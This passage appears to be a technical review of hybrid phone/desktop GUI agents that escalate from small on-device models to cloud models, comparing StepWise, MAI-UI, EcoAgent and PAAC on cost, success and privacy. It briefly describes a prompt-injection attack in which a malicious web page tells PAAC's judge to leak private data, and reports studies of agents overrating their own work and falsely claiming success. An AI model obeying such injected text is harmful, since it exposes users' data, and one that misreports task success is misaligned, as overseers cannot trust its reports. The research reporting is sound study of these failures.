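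Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a limit for the whole run, using a threshold that should raise an alarm in no more than 10% of successful runs. Their monitor, which combines the agent's language, its timing and changes on the screen, caught about 41% of failures. Raising an alarm after a fixed number of steps caught 34% under the same limit. Much of the useful signal is therefore the length of failed runs, but Wei and colleagues didn't compare their stuck monitor with a step counter. Kumar and colleagues' monitor also caught none of the failures in media-player and document tasks, which typically ended quickly and with little repetition.

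### From a correct alarm to a better result

A correct alarm is useful only if the response to it helps. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in success rate as

p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the interventions produced a small gain.

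On question-answering tasks, the same method reduced one model's success from 64% to 38%. The monitor itself was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94 in offline tests. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The drop in success came from the method's response, which was only to undo the agent's last action or add a warning.

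A stronger model can respond better to an alarm. In Kumar and colleagues' system, an alarm brought in Claude Opus 5 to correct the agent or make it plan again, and 23 tasks that had originally failed then succeeded. The monitor also flagged 46 runs that had originally succeeded, and 8 of these failed when rerun with the stronger model available. The net gain was 15 tasks, although some of the changes in both directions were probably due to chance variation between runs.

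*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. By that standard, StepWise's success rates matter more than its F1 scores.

### Results on OSWorld and WebArena

Wei and colleagues tested four combinations of models on OSWorld. The cloud share is the fraction of steps that the cloud model performed.

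| Device model | Cloud model | Success | Cost per task | Time per request | Cloud share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | none | 43.3% | $0.022 | 2.6 s | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 30.8% | $0.018 | 3.9 s | 0% |
| none | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1% | $0.881 | 6.4 s | 100% |
| none | Kimi K2.5 | 60.1% | $0.132 | 8.3 s | 100% |
| EvoCUA-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4% | $0.224 | 4.1 s | 39.4% |
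| EvoCUA-8B | Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | $0.051 | 4.5 s | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3% | $0.423 | 5.2 s | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Kimi K2.5 | 59.3% | $0.078 | 6.5 s | 62.6% |

With Kimi K2.5 as the cloud model, EvoCUA-8B closed 89% of the gap in success rate between the two models and cost 61% less than using Kimi alone. Qwen3-VL-8B started 12.5 percentage points lower but ended at about the same success rate because it called the cloud model more often. Wei and colleagues conclude that the cloud model mostly determines success and the device model mostly determines cost. A weaker device model also sends more of the user's screens to the cloud.

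They also tested StepWise on a verified version of WebArena, a benchmark of realistic tasks on websites.

| Device model | Cloud model | Success | Cost per task | Time per request | Cloud share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek-32B | none | 30.3% | $0.005 | 3.9 s | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | none | 37.6% | $0.001 | 6.9 s | 0% |
| none | GPT-5 mini | 55.0% | $0.053 | 11.1 s | 100% |
| none | GPT-5.2 | 60.1% | $0.335 | 19.6 s | 100% |
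| gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 mini | 51.3% | $0.027 | 8.5 s | 69.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | $0.211 | 12.2 s | 66.9% |
| AgentTrek-32B | GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | $0.028 | 9.4 s | 59.9% |
| AgentTrek-32B | GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | $0.208 | 13.4 s | 56.3% |

The combined systems again came close to the cloud model's success rate, but the cloud model performed more than half of the steps in every combination.

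Wei and colleagues didn't compare StepWise with random escalation, but an estimate from their figures shows that the monitors clearly did better than chance in this experiment. EvoCUA-8B called Kimi in 48.2% of OSWorld tasks. Giving Kimi a random 48.2% of tasks from the start would have completed about 51% of all tasks at about $0.075 each, while StepWise completed 58.2% at $0.051 each.

The device model also seems to have done little after the cloud model stepped in. In the same experiment, the cloud model appeared in 48.2% of tasks and performed 40.5% of all steps. If those tasks were of average length, it performed about 84% of their steps. They were probably longer than average, which would lower this figure, but the cloud model must still have kept control for many steps after many of the escalations. For gpt-oss-20b with GPT-5 mini on WebArena, the same calculation gives 99%.

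### Two monitors, and checks at fixed intervals

Wei and colleagues also ran StepWise with no monitors, with each monitor separately, and with the two together. Either monitor improved results over the device model alone, and using the two together gave the best results on both benchmarks. The stuck monitor helped more with models that repeated themselves, while the milestone monitor helped more with gpt-oss-20b, which repeated itself less but was more likely to drift.

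This fits the idea that the monitors catch different failures, but doesn't prove it. A system with two triggers probably calls the cloud model more often than one with a single trigger, and using a stronger model more often can raise success even when the calls are poorly timed. A fairer comparison would give every version the same number of cloud steps.

Another experiment replaced both monitors with a check by the cloud model every 3, 5 or 7 steps. These are the results for the best of the three intervals:

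| Benchmark and models | Trigger | Success | Cost per task | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 | Fixed interval | 55.1% | $0.07 | 27.1 |
| OSWorld, EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 | Both monitors | 58.2% | $0.05 | 25.2 |
| WebArena, AgentTrek-32B with GPT-5.2 | Fixed interval | 52.5% | $0.24 | 13.3 |
| WebArena, AgentTrek-32B with GPT-5.2 | Both monitors | 58.8% | $0.21 | 12.0 |

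The monitors were cheaper than fixed checks on both benchmarks. Checking a 25-step task every five steps takes five checks, while the milestone monitor would flag about two steps, judging by its test results. The difference in success on OSWorld is about 11 tasks, which could be partly luck, but the difference on WebArena is larger and is measured over more than 800 tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that fixed checks work worse on WebArena because its tasks are short, so a check can come before anything has gone wrong or too late to help.

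The experiment doesn't show that milestones are better moments to check than fixed intervals, because the fixed-interval version also lacked the stuck monitor. Comparing fixed-interval checks with the milestone monitor alone would test this.

### A test with a stronger cloud model

Wang, Oh and colleagues later ran StepWise's released monitor on 262 OSWorld tasks and got much weaker results, using EvoCUA-8B as the device model and Claude Opus 5 as the cloud model. StepWise escalated 49.6% of the tasks and completed 58.40%, at $0.2824 per task. EvoCUA-8B alone completed 42.37% and Opus 5 alone completed 72.90%, so StepWise closed only about 53% of the gap between the two models.

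They report that random escalation completed 59.98% of tasks while escalating only 45.4% of them. But that baseline seems to have had an advantage, because its figures make sense only if a cloud model planned the task for the device model, even on tasks that weren't escalated. Without this planning, choosing at random between EvoCUA-8B and Opus 5 at StepWise's escalation rate would complete about 57.5% of tasks for slightly over $0.25 per task. StepWise therefore did about as well as random choice in this test, although it had beaten random choice by almost seven points in Wei and colleagues' own test.

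One possible explanation is that late escalation wastes more of a stronger model's ability. Opus 5 could have completed many of these tasks if it had worked on them from the start, but with StepWise it had to continue from wherever the device model left off, using only the actions left from a limit of 50. The thresholds may also have been wrong for the new pair of models. The test covers only that pair, and the researchers who ran it were proposing a competing system.

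That system, LEASH, uses the device model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers produce while it chooses an action. It compares them with activations from earlier successful and failed runs:

risk = (distance from successes)² − (distance from failures)²

A higher score means the current state looks more like past failures. LEASH can hand the task to the cloud model before the first action or after any later one, and the cloud model then keeps control until the end. With EvoCUA-8B and Opus 5, LEASH completed 67.18% of tasks for $0.3627 each. Some of its lead over StepWise may come from the cloud planner and extra checks after the handoff.

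Wang, Oh and colleagues report AUROCs for LEASH's step-by-step score with two device models, and both were only slightly better than guessing, at 0.609 and 0.575. The full system still beat random escalation by 10.6 and 6.6 points with those models. The contrast with Vasudev and colleagues' monitor, which was accurate but harmful, suggests that even a weak warning signal can be useful when a capable model takes over.

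When LEASH escalates still matters. On the tasks it escalated most often, its own timing gave 64.6% success at $0.67 per task. When the researchers shuffled the moments of escalation, success fell to 60.4% and the cost rose to $0.79.

The two systems also give the cloud model different accounts of the earlier work. StepWise rewrites the history as if the cloud model had taken the earlier steps itself. LEASH passes on up to six recent steps, with a warning that a weaker agent took them without completing the task. In one case, the device model was stuck in an unresponsive macro window until LEASH escalated at step 11. The cloud model abandoned the window, wrote a script in the terminal and finished the task. Neither group tested the two kinds of handoff against each other, so it isn't clear whether the warning leads to such changes of approach.

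### Models too large for most phones

The "small" models in StepWise's experiments had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues measured their speed on two H100s, which are data-centre processors. EvoCUA-8B took 2.6 seconds per request on this hardware, compared with 8.3 seconds for Kimi. This time saving may disappear on a phone. Park and colleagues' phone model took slightly longer per step than Kimi, even though it had only a quarter as many parameters as EvoCUA-8B.

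A phone-sized model would probably also get stuck more often than EvoCUA-8B and need the cloud for a larger share of its steps. The monitors are small enough for a phone, but they depend on the device model's written explanation of each action. Skipping the explanations would make an agent on a phone much faster, but both monitors would then have little input except a list of taps.

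## How MAI-UI trains the device model to watch itself

StepWise's monitors read only text, so they can't check an agent's account of its progress against the screen. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang et al., December 2025) describes a system in which the device model monitors itself and can use screenshots to do so. MAI-UI is a family of GUI agents from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab with 2 to 235 billion parameters. The device model is the smallest and can fit on a phone.

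### One model with two jobs

At each step, the device model looks at the screen and chooses an action. Every few steps, it also reviews the trajectory so far and judges whether it still fits the user's instruction. It looks for:

- actions that failed to execute
- repeated actions that bring no progress
- incorrect inputs, such as the wrong text in a search box
- any other deviation from the task

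If the trajectory still fits, the device model continues. If not, it writes a short error summary, and the system calls the cloud model unless the current context contains sensitive data.

Using one model for both jobs saves memory, because a separate monitor of the same size would double the number of parameters on the phone. But at the speeds Park and colleagues measured on a phone, checking every four steps would make a task take about 19% longer if each check needed as much computation as a step.

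Zhou and colleagues train the device model on agent data and monitor data together. The agent data teaches it to understand screens, locate buttons and carry out tasks. The monitor data contains decisions about whether a trajectory fits its instruction, the reasoning behind those decisions, and error summaries.

The MAI-UI paper argues that prompting alone is unlikely to make a monitor reliable across so many apps, layouts and kinds of failure. Jiang and Huang's phone system, by contrast, has a monitor that relies on prompting. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare a trained monitor with a prompted one or report how many failures its monitor catches.

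*GUI-Reflection* (2025) also treats noticing mistakes as a skill that needs its own training. In one exercise, a model sees the screen that followed an action and must judge whether the action achieved a particular purpose.

### A handover from start to finish

Suppose the user asks for the 7:30 alarm, but the device model turns on a bedtime schedule with a 7:30 wake-up time. A successful handover would work like this:

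1. At the next check, the device model compares the instruction with the trajectory and decides that they no longer match.
2. It writes an error summary, such as "The agent turned on the bedtime schedule. The 7:30 alarm is still off."
3. The system finds no sensitive data in the context and calls the cloud model.
4. A shared memory on the phone holds the instruction, the earlier screenshots, and the device model's thoughts and actions. It converts this history into the cloud model's action format.
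5. The cloud model uses the current screen, the history and the summary to continue. It turns off the schedule, opens the Alarm tab, turns on the alarm and finishes.

The conversion in step 4 is useful when the two models describe actions differently, for example if one writes "tap" and the other "click". In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, both models came from the MAI-UI family, so the memory probably had little to convert. The memory can also convert in the other direction, which would let the device model resume after the cloud model. However, Zhou and colleagues describe the cloud model as completing the task and give no rule for returning control.

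The cloud model needs the summary because it takes over a task that has already gone wrong. In this example, the screen shows a switch turned on beside "7:30", and the history contains the device model's reasons for turning it on. A cloud model that relied on this history might declare the task complete, or turn on the alarm but leave the unwanted schedule running. The summary identifies the mistake, so the cloud model can turn off the schedule as well as turn on the alarm.

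A wrong summary could mislead the cloud model, just as a wrong history could. The model that made the mistake also has to explain it, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often its explanations are correct.

### What the summary added

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. The device model had 2 billion parameters and the cloud model had 32 billion. They also tested a version without error summaries, and one that switched to the cloud model at random but as often as the full system. The middle three rows of this table are calculated from the gains they report, assuming that the 7.7% gain over random switching is in percentage points.

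| Setting | Success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Device model alone | 49.1% | 57 |
| Random switching | 57.8% | 67 |
| Monitor without error summary | 58.6% | 68 |
| Monitor with error summary | 65.5% | 76 |
| Cloud model alone | 73.3% | 85 |

The full system improved on the device model by a third and closed about 68% of the gap between it and the cloud model. Without the error summary, the system completed only about one more task than random switching did, and the summary added another eight. Most of the advantage over random switching therefore seems to come from explaining the problem to the cloud model rather than from choosing a better moment to call it. These differences are small enough to be partly luck, and Zhou and colleagues mention no repeated runs.

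The device model performed 42.7% of the steps, which gives a cloud share of 57.3%. It completed 40.5% of the tasks without help from the cloud. If the system escalated all the others, a simpler system that sent the same number of tasks, chosen at random, to the cloud model from the start would have completed about 63.5% of all tasks. That is only two or three tasks fewer than the full system completed, with a similar cloud share. This estimate is higher than the result for random switching, perhaps because a cloud model that starts the task has no earlier mistakes to repair.

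Zhou and colleagues also report a 42.7% reduction in cloud calls compared with using the cloud model alone. Both figures can be right only if the combined system takes the same total number of steps as the cloud model alone. If it took 20% more steps, the reduction would be about 31%.

Other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment with the same pair of models, because the *MAI-UI* project page lists only the versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters as openly available.

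### Shared blind spots

A model that misreads a screen may therefore misjudge its own progress. In *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, a follow-up to MAI-UI, Zhou, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed every failed run by the large model Qwen 3.7 Plus on two benchmarks that use real phones. Misread screens accounted for 24.7% of the failures and loops for 14.3%. In a typical misreading, the model mistook the grey hint in a text box for entered text and kept trying to delete it instead of typing over it.

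If the same model reviewed that run, it might make the same mistake and judge each attempt to be sensible. It would have a better chance of noticing the repetition, which is visible in the list of actions. But even this can be hard, because loops often begin when the model fails to notice that the screen hasn't changed.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal proof for the extreme case in which two screens look identical to a model. The model's report will be the same whichever screen it sees, so the report can't reveal the difference. The proof assumes that the model sees the screens separately, and a model that sees both together may be able to tell them apart. A self-monitor may therefore notice differences that the agent missed, because it can compare several screenshots from the trajectory, while the agent may have looked mainly at the latest one.

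The closest evidence on MAI-UI itself is discouraging. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested its 8-billion-parameter version on phone tasks where the correct action at each step was known. The model's usual choice was correct 64.4% of the time. When it proposed three actions and then chose among them, accuracy fell to 62.7%, although the three included a correct action 67.3% of the time.

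Xu and colleagues conclude that small models are almost unable to correct themselves without outside information. They also found that phone agents tend to propose very similar actions and stick to their original choice. Even the larger Qwen3-VL-32B improved by only 0.1 percentage points when it chose between its own proposals. Zhou and colleagues describe monitor training only for their on-device model, so this experiment probably shows what prompting alone can achieve. It also tested choosing a single action, which is in some ways harder than noticing that a whole trajectory has gone wrong.

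### Why models go easy on themselves

A model that can recognise a mistake may still judge its own work too kindly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate code they had just written. When the code appeared in a new conversation, as if the user had supplied it, the ratings separated correct from incorrect code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code appeared in the model's previous reply, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

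The bias was much weaker when a model rated another model's work. A developer who tests a monitor on trajectories from other agents could therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own. Khullar and colleagues studied large models, mostly on code, but their results suggest a simple precaution for a phone agent, which could run each check in a new conversation and present the trajectory as material to review. Zhou and colleagues don't describe how they format their checks.

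Other studies also found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that Gemini-based agents predicted a 77% chance of success after finishing their tasks, but only 22% succeeded. Asking the agents to look for bugs tended to make their estimates more accurate. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent predicted in each of 54 rounds that its change would help, but 56% of the changes had no benefit or made things worse.

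A separate monitor would avoid some, but not all, of this bias. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that models from more than 13 families were too ready to approve the work of web and computer agents. Its remedy is to have the model describe what good behaviour would look like before it judges the trajectory. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained little from checking their own solutions and often gained more from a checker in a different model family. On a phone, a second model would have to be small to fit in memory.

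A large model, at least, can judge a trajectory from screenshots. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compared Qwen3-VL-Plus with human reviewers on 518 checkpoints from desktop tasks. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most disagreements arose because the result was hard to see, for example when another window covered it, and few came from faulty logic. If a small device model's errors follow the same pattern, most will come from misreading the screen, and better reasoning won't help much with those.

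### Preventing loops during training

MAI-UI's training also discourages loops. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives a reward for completing them. Zhou and colleagues subtract a penalty from this reward when the model repeats an action or a cycle of three to five actions. Actions of the same type with different details, such as taps on different buttons, don't count as repetition.

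The penalty works by preventing loops and needs no extra computation on the phone. This stage of training raised the device model's success on AndroidWorld from 45.1% to 49.1%, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how much of the gain came from the penalty. The penalty may also make monitoring harder, because if training removes the obvious loops, a larger share of the remaining failures will be drift and misread screens, which the model is less likely to recognise.

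The follow-up system, Qwen-UI-Agent, keeps a penalty for repetition and adds practice on situations where agents often get stuck. Its score on a test of such situations rose from 72.9% to 82.4%. After further training on complete tasks, it checked its results more often on OSWorld, and false claims of success fell by 11.2%.

A self-check can work despite a blind spot if the agent collects new evidence before judging its work again. In one example, Qwen-UI-Agent had to add a chart to a file. Before the further training, it ran a script that counted the charts, found one and declared success, although the chart was empty. After the training, it reopened the file, found a problem and fixed it. A phone agent could similarly reopen the list of alarms before it finishes, though this would take a few extra steps. However, Qwen-UI-Agent's computer-use results come from a model with 27 billion parameters,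 so a phone-sized model may not learn this habit as well.

### When private data keeps a failing task on the phone

MAI-UI prioritizes privacy over reliability. If the monitor detects a failure while the context contains sensitive data, the system blocks the handover to the cloud model, and the device model continues alone.

Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this with a login task. The device model kept tapping the Login button without entering a password. The monitor flagged the problem and proposed switching to the cloud model, but a separate privacy monitor detected the credentials and blocked the switch. The device model then corrected its mistake and finished the task.

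This is only one case, and such recoveries may be uncommon, since even Lee and Choi's much larger agent rarely escaped suspected loops on its own. Blocking the cloud model also removes help where mistakes may matter most, such as in banking or medical apps.

The privacy rule's effect on success depends on how often sensitive data appears. If the rule blocked a quarter of the escalations on AndroidWorld, and those tasks were otherwise typical, the system's gain over the device model would fall from 16.4 to about 12.3 percentage points, and overall success would be about 61%. Zhou and colleagues introduce the privacy monitor as an addition for the login example, so their main result of 65.5% success probably doesn't include this loss.

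The rule also doesn't specify which screens count as the current context. If the system checks only the latest screen, it could still send the cloud model an earlier screenshot that shows a bank balance. If it checks the whole history, one private screen could prevent a handover for the rest of the task. Sensitive data might also appear after the cloud model has taken over, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain what happens then.

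*CORE*, a system from 2025, sends the cloud model only selected parts of the screen. MAI-UI can already pause a task to ask the user a question, so it could also ask for permission to use the cloud model or let the user complete the private step.

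## Systems in which the cloud plans and the device checks the result

In one design, the cloud model writes a plan that states what the screen should show after each step, and the device only has to check whether the screen matches. StepWise and MAI-UI both judge a step without a written statement of what it should achieve.

*EcoAgent* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for a phone agent. The cloud model plans the task at the start and again after a failed check, and the device model carries out every step. The cloud's share of the steps is therefore zero, and the cost depends on how often the cloud model plans.

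### How EcoAgent checks a step

EcoAgent uses three models. The planner is GPT-4o, in the cloud. The executor is a small model trained to operate screens, either ShowUI with 2 billion parameters or OS-Atlas-Pro with 4 billion. The observer, also meant for the device, is Qwen2-VL-2B, a general model that reads images and text. A task runs as follows:

1. The planner receives the user's instruction and a screenshot of the starting screen. It splits the task into subgoals and writes an action and an expected result for each.
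2. The executor carries out the next action.
3. The observer compares the new screen with the expected result and returns a pass or a fail.
4. The observer also writes a short description of the screen and adds it to a memory.
5. After a pass, the executor moves on to the next action. After a fail, the planner uses the instruction, the old plan and the memory to write a new plan.

In symbols, the check is

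rₜ = C(sₜ₊₁, eₜ)

where sₜ₊₁ is the screen after the action, eₜ the expected result and C the observer. Deciding whether an agent has drifted normally takes some understanding of the task. Here it becomes a comparison between one picture and one sentence, which is a more realistic job for a 2-billion-parameter model.

Yi and colleagues added a separate observer because training on screen data had weakened the executor's language ability, and the executor had difficulty judging whether its actions had worked. The phone must therefore hold another 2 billion parameters in memory.

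### The alarm task, and three ways the check can fail

For the instruction "Turn on my 7:30 alarm", the planner might write:

| Step | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the Clock app | The Clock app is open |
| 2 | Tap the Alarm tab | A list of alarms appears, including one for 7:30 |
| 3 | Tap the switch beside 7:30 | The 7:30 alarm is on |

If the executor taps the Bedtime tab by mistake at step 2, the screen shows a bedtime schedule with a 7:30 wake-up time but no list of alarms, so the check fails. The observer's description shows that the Bedtime tab is open, so the planner produces a new plan that starts with a tap on the Alarm tab. The system catches the mistake after one wrong tap, before the agent has switched anything on.

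The check depends on the quality of the expectation, and the planner wrote all three before it had seen the Clock app. If the first expectation had been that the app would open on the list of alarms, step 1 would have failed on a phone where the app opens on the stopwatch, causing one unnecessary cloud call. Misinterpreting the task is worse, because the observer compares the screen with the plan, not with the user's instruction. If the planner misinterpreted the task as turning on the bedtime schedule, the executor would turn it on and pass every check.

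The device can also miss a mistake if the expected result is described too vaguely. "The switch beside 7:30 is on" is true of both the alarm and the bedtime schedule. Adding detail helps only up to a point, since "the switch turns blue" would fail on a phone with a green colour theme even when the switch is on.

Pop-ups cause the opposite problem. If a request for permission to send notifications covers the list of alarms, step 2 fails even though the tap was correct. A new plan is sometimes the right response. An earlier version of *EcoAgent* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-step task in which the agent was adding a contact when a permission request appeared that the plan didn't include. The observer reported a mismatch, the planner adapted the plan, and the agent finished with only two cloud calls. But a cloud call is wasteful for a low-battery notice that one tap would close,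 or for a page that needs another second to load. The device could wait and check again first, but EcoAgent's procedure replans immediately.

EcoAgent also stops as soon as the last step passes, so if the plan leaves out part of the task, the procedure doesn't catch the omission.

### Turning screenshots into text

To replan, the planner needs a record of how the agent reached the current screen. A screenshot takes more than 1,400 tokens, whereas the observer's description takes 50 to 150. After six steps, a history made of descriptions takes 300 to 900 tokens, compared with more than 8,400 for screenshots.

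Yi and colleagues also present the descriptions as a privacy measure. The descriptions reveal less than full screenshots, but a description of a chat could still include the sender's name and the message. The cloud also receives the starting screen as an image. Yi and colleagues don't measure how much private information reaches the cloud.

The planner also depends on the observer to read the screen correctly. If the observer misreads the screen, it may mark a failed step as successful and record the same error in the memory.

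Writing the descriptions also takes time. Each one would take about 3 to 8 seconds at the speed Dong and Jiang measured on a phone for a model twice the observer's size, so the observer might need half as long. EcoAgent writes a description after every step, although the planner uses them only after a failure. Keeping the screenshots on the phone and describing them only when a check fails would avoid much of this work.

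### Results on AndroidWorld

Yi and colleagues compared EcoAgent with several other agents on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. AppAgent and M3A run entirely on GPT-4o in the cloud, and M3A uses a second GPT-4o agent to check the first. UGround keeps planning and checking in the cloud and uses a device model only to find the right place on the screen.

| System | Success | Cloud calls per task | Cloud tokens per task | Time per step |
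|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI alone | 7.0% | 0 | 0 | 1.2 s |
| AppAgent | 11.2% | 6.46 | 15,309 | 7.1 s |
| M3A | 28.4% | 13.39 | 87,469 | 15.3 s |
| UGround, 2-billion version | 32.8% | 12.21 | 45,192 | 18.2 s |
| EcoAgent with ShowUI | 25.6% | 1.87 | 3,545 | 3.9 s |
| EcoAgent with OS-Atlas-Pro | 27.6% | 1.53 | 3,240 | not reported |

With OS-Atlas-Pro, EcoAgent almost matched M3A's success rate while using about a ninth as many cloud calls and a twenty-seventh as many tokens. UGround completed about six more tasks than EcoAgent but made eight times as many calls.

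The savings may be smaller in practice. The 2025 version states that the averages for calls and tokens cover only successful tasks, and the 2026 version reports the same numbers. EcoAgent failed almost three-quarters of the tasks, and these averages would leave out any run that replanned repeatedly before failing. The 3.9 seconds per step also looks optimistic for a phone, where Park and colleagues' agent took more than twice as long even without a separate observer. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that running such models entirely on the device is still difficult.

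They also measured what each part of the system added:

| Version | With ShowUI | With OS-Atlas-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 7.0% | 4.3% |
| Executor and initial cloud plan | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| Executor, plan, checks and replanning | 25.6% | 27.6% |

With OS-Atlas-Pro, the plan raised the number of completed tasks from 5 to 22, and checking with replanning raised it to 32. Those 32 tasks needed about 17 new plans in total and averaged 5.33 steps each, so the observer rejected roughly one step in ten. Yi and colleagues don't report how many of these rejections were correct. They also removed checking and replanning together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gain depends on an accurate observer. Testing a version that replanned after randomly chosen steps would help show this.

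The success rates are out of date. Agent S2, another cloud system built on GPT-4o, completed 54.3% of the tasks in the same comparison, and V-Droid, an 8-billion-parameter device model, completed 59.5%. Without help from the cloud, MAI-UI's device model also did far better than EcoAgent. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reports 71.6% for GUI-Owl-1.5, a family of models that run on phones, computers and servers.

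Yi and colleagues suggest using V-Droid as the executor but didn't test it. A stronger executor would make fewer mistakes for the observer to catch, while pop-ups and poor expectations would still cause false alarms. The checks might therefore help less than they did with ShowUI and OS-Atlas-Pro.

### PAAC: planning without the private details

EcoAgent's descriptions are short, but they can still contain private details. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces such details with labelled placeholders before any text leaves the device. It works with text and software tools, such as a calculator or an airline's booking system, and doesn't operate a screen.

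In one of their examples, Alice has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent, and the user asks how much will be left. PAAC would handle the request like this:

1. The device model marks the private details, and a simple program replaces them with the placeholders BALANCE and RENT.
2. The cloud model plans the calculation as subtract(BALANCE, RENT).
3. The program puts the real numbers back, and the device runs the calculation.
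4. The device model, acting as a judge, reads the result. It writes a short summary, gives feedback and decides whether the task is complete.
5. The program masks the summary and feedback, and the device sends them to the cloud model.
6. If both models consider the task complete, the device model writes the final answer. Otherwise, the cloud model plans another step, up to a limit of ten.

The placeholders have to keep the meaning of what they replace. If the device had disguised the amounts as $1,500 and $980 instead, the cloud model might have subtracted them itself and answered $520 without calling the calculator.

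The judge checks every step, as EcoAgent's observer does, but it has no written expectation to compare the result with. It reads the user's original request and the cloud model's reasoning, the action and the result. It can therefore detect a step that doesn't serve the request, even if the cloud model planned it that way. It receives only the current step, which keeps its input short but leaves out the earlier work.

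### Why both models must agree

The cloud model has the whole plan but receives only masked summaries of the results, while the device model receives the real result of the latest step but not the plan's full history. Suppose a user wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The device model might mark the task complete once the cancellation succeeds, although the refund is still missing. The cloud model might mark it complete after requesting the refund, although the booking system returned an error. Requiring both models to agree that the task is complete should prevent either mistake from ending it.

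Yuan and colleagues tested this rule on three benchmarks. Two come from τ²-Bench, in which agents handle airline and retail customer service, and the third is GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. The device model was Qwen3-4B and the cloud model was Gemini 3 Flash. These success rates are averages over four levels of privacy protection, with a cloud model that plans one step at a time:

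| Who decides that the task is done | Airline | Retail | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device model | 70.0% | 52.5% | 46.2% |
| Cloud model | 83.8% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Both together | 86.2% | 71.2% | 47.5% |

Joint agreement was much better than leaving the decision to the device model on the two customer-service benchmarks, but hardly better than leaving it to the cloud model, and on GAIA it was worse. The result varied with the planning method. When the cloud model split GAIA tasks into parallel parts, success was 22.5% if it decided alone and 63.8% with joint agreement. Across the 12 combinations of benchmark and planning method, joint agreement had the highest average in seven, tied for the highest in three and was lower in two. Some of these differences amount to only one or two runs, so the case for a second vote from a 4-billion-parameter model is plausible but not strong.

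### PAAC's success and leakage

Yuan and colleagues measured leakage as the share of private details that remained in the text sent to the cloud. At the strictest level, the private details included names, contact details, dates and order numbers, along with prices and products in the customer-service tasks. These are the results with step-by-step planning:

| Benchmark | Device model alone | PAAC, strictest masking | Leakage at that level | PAAC, no masking | Cloud model alone, no masking |
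|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 49.3% | 64.0% | 15.7% | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| Retail | 37.7% | 58.5% | 16.2% | 89.8% | 59.6% |
| GAIA | 5.0% | 31.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% | 48.3% |

Even with the strictest masking, PAAC completed more tasks than the device model could alone, but the masking lowered its success rate by 20 to 31 percentage points. The GAIA results are less certain because they cover only 20 tasks. When Yuan and colleagues instead gave the cloud model text masked by standard pattern-matching software, about half of the private details in the customer-service tasks leaked. The success rate with this software was similar to PAAC's on the airline tasks but only 28.4% on the retail ones.

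On the retail tasks, PAAC did far better than the cloud model alone, even without masking. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which gives the cloud model short findings instead of raw tool output. The judge both evaluates and summarizes each result, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two, so better summaries may account for much of the gain.

The remaining leakage comes mainly from details that the device model fails to recognise. If a text contains n private details on average and the device model finds a share r of them, then

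average number of leaks ≥ (1 − r) × n

If there are 20 details to mask and the device model finds 85% of them, at least three reach the cloud on average, even if the program masks the rest perfectly. The placeholders can also reveal information, as RENT shows that the user pays rent. They also hide facts that the cloud model could have used. If a placeholder replaces the name of a city, the model can't use what it learned about that city in training and has to rely on tools such as maps and web search.

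Because the judge reads whatever the tools return, a malicious web page could instruct it to pass private data to the cloud. In one test on puzzles about family relationships, the judge rejected only 15.7% of attacks written with knowledge of its instructions. The other attacks still leaked no names, because the program records the private details in the user's request before any tool runs and keeps masking them even if a later result misleads the device model.

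Checking and masking would be slow on a phone. On an Apple M4 Pro, a chip for laptops and desktops, the device model took 47 seconds per airline task, including almost 30 seconds to mask the initial request. The model wrote 2,768 tokens per task, which alone would take more than two and a half minutes at the speed Dong and Jiang measured on a phone for a model of the same size.

### Hybrid Compute: moving work to the device for privacy

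In September 2026, the AI company Perplexity launched Hybrid Compute, a commercial system that also divides tasks between a cloud model and a local one. It is part of Perplexity's agent, Computer, and runs on Macs. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes how a cloud model splits the task into parts and passes those that involve private files to a model on the user's Mac. In Perplexity's demonstration, the local model updated a legal brief using confidential case files while a cloud agent searched public case law.

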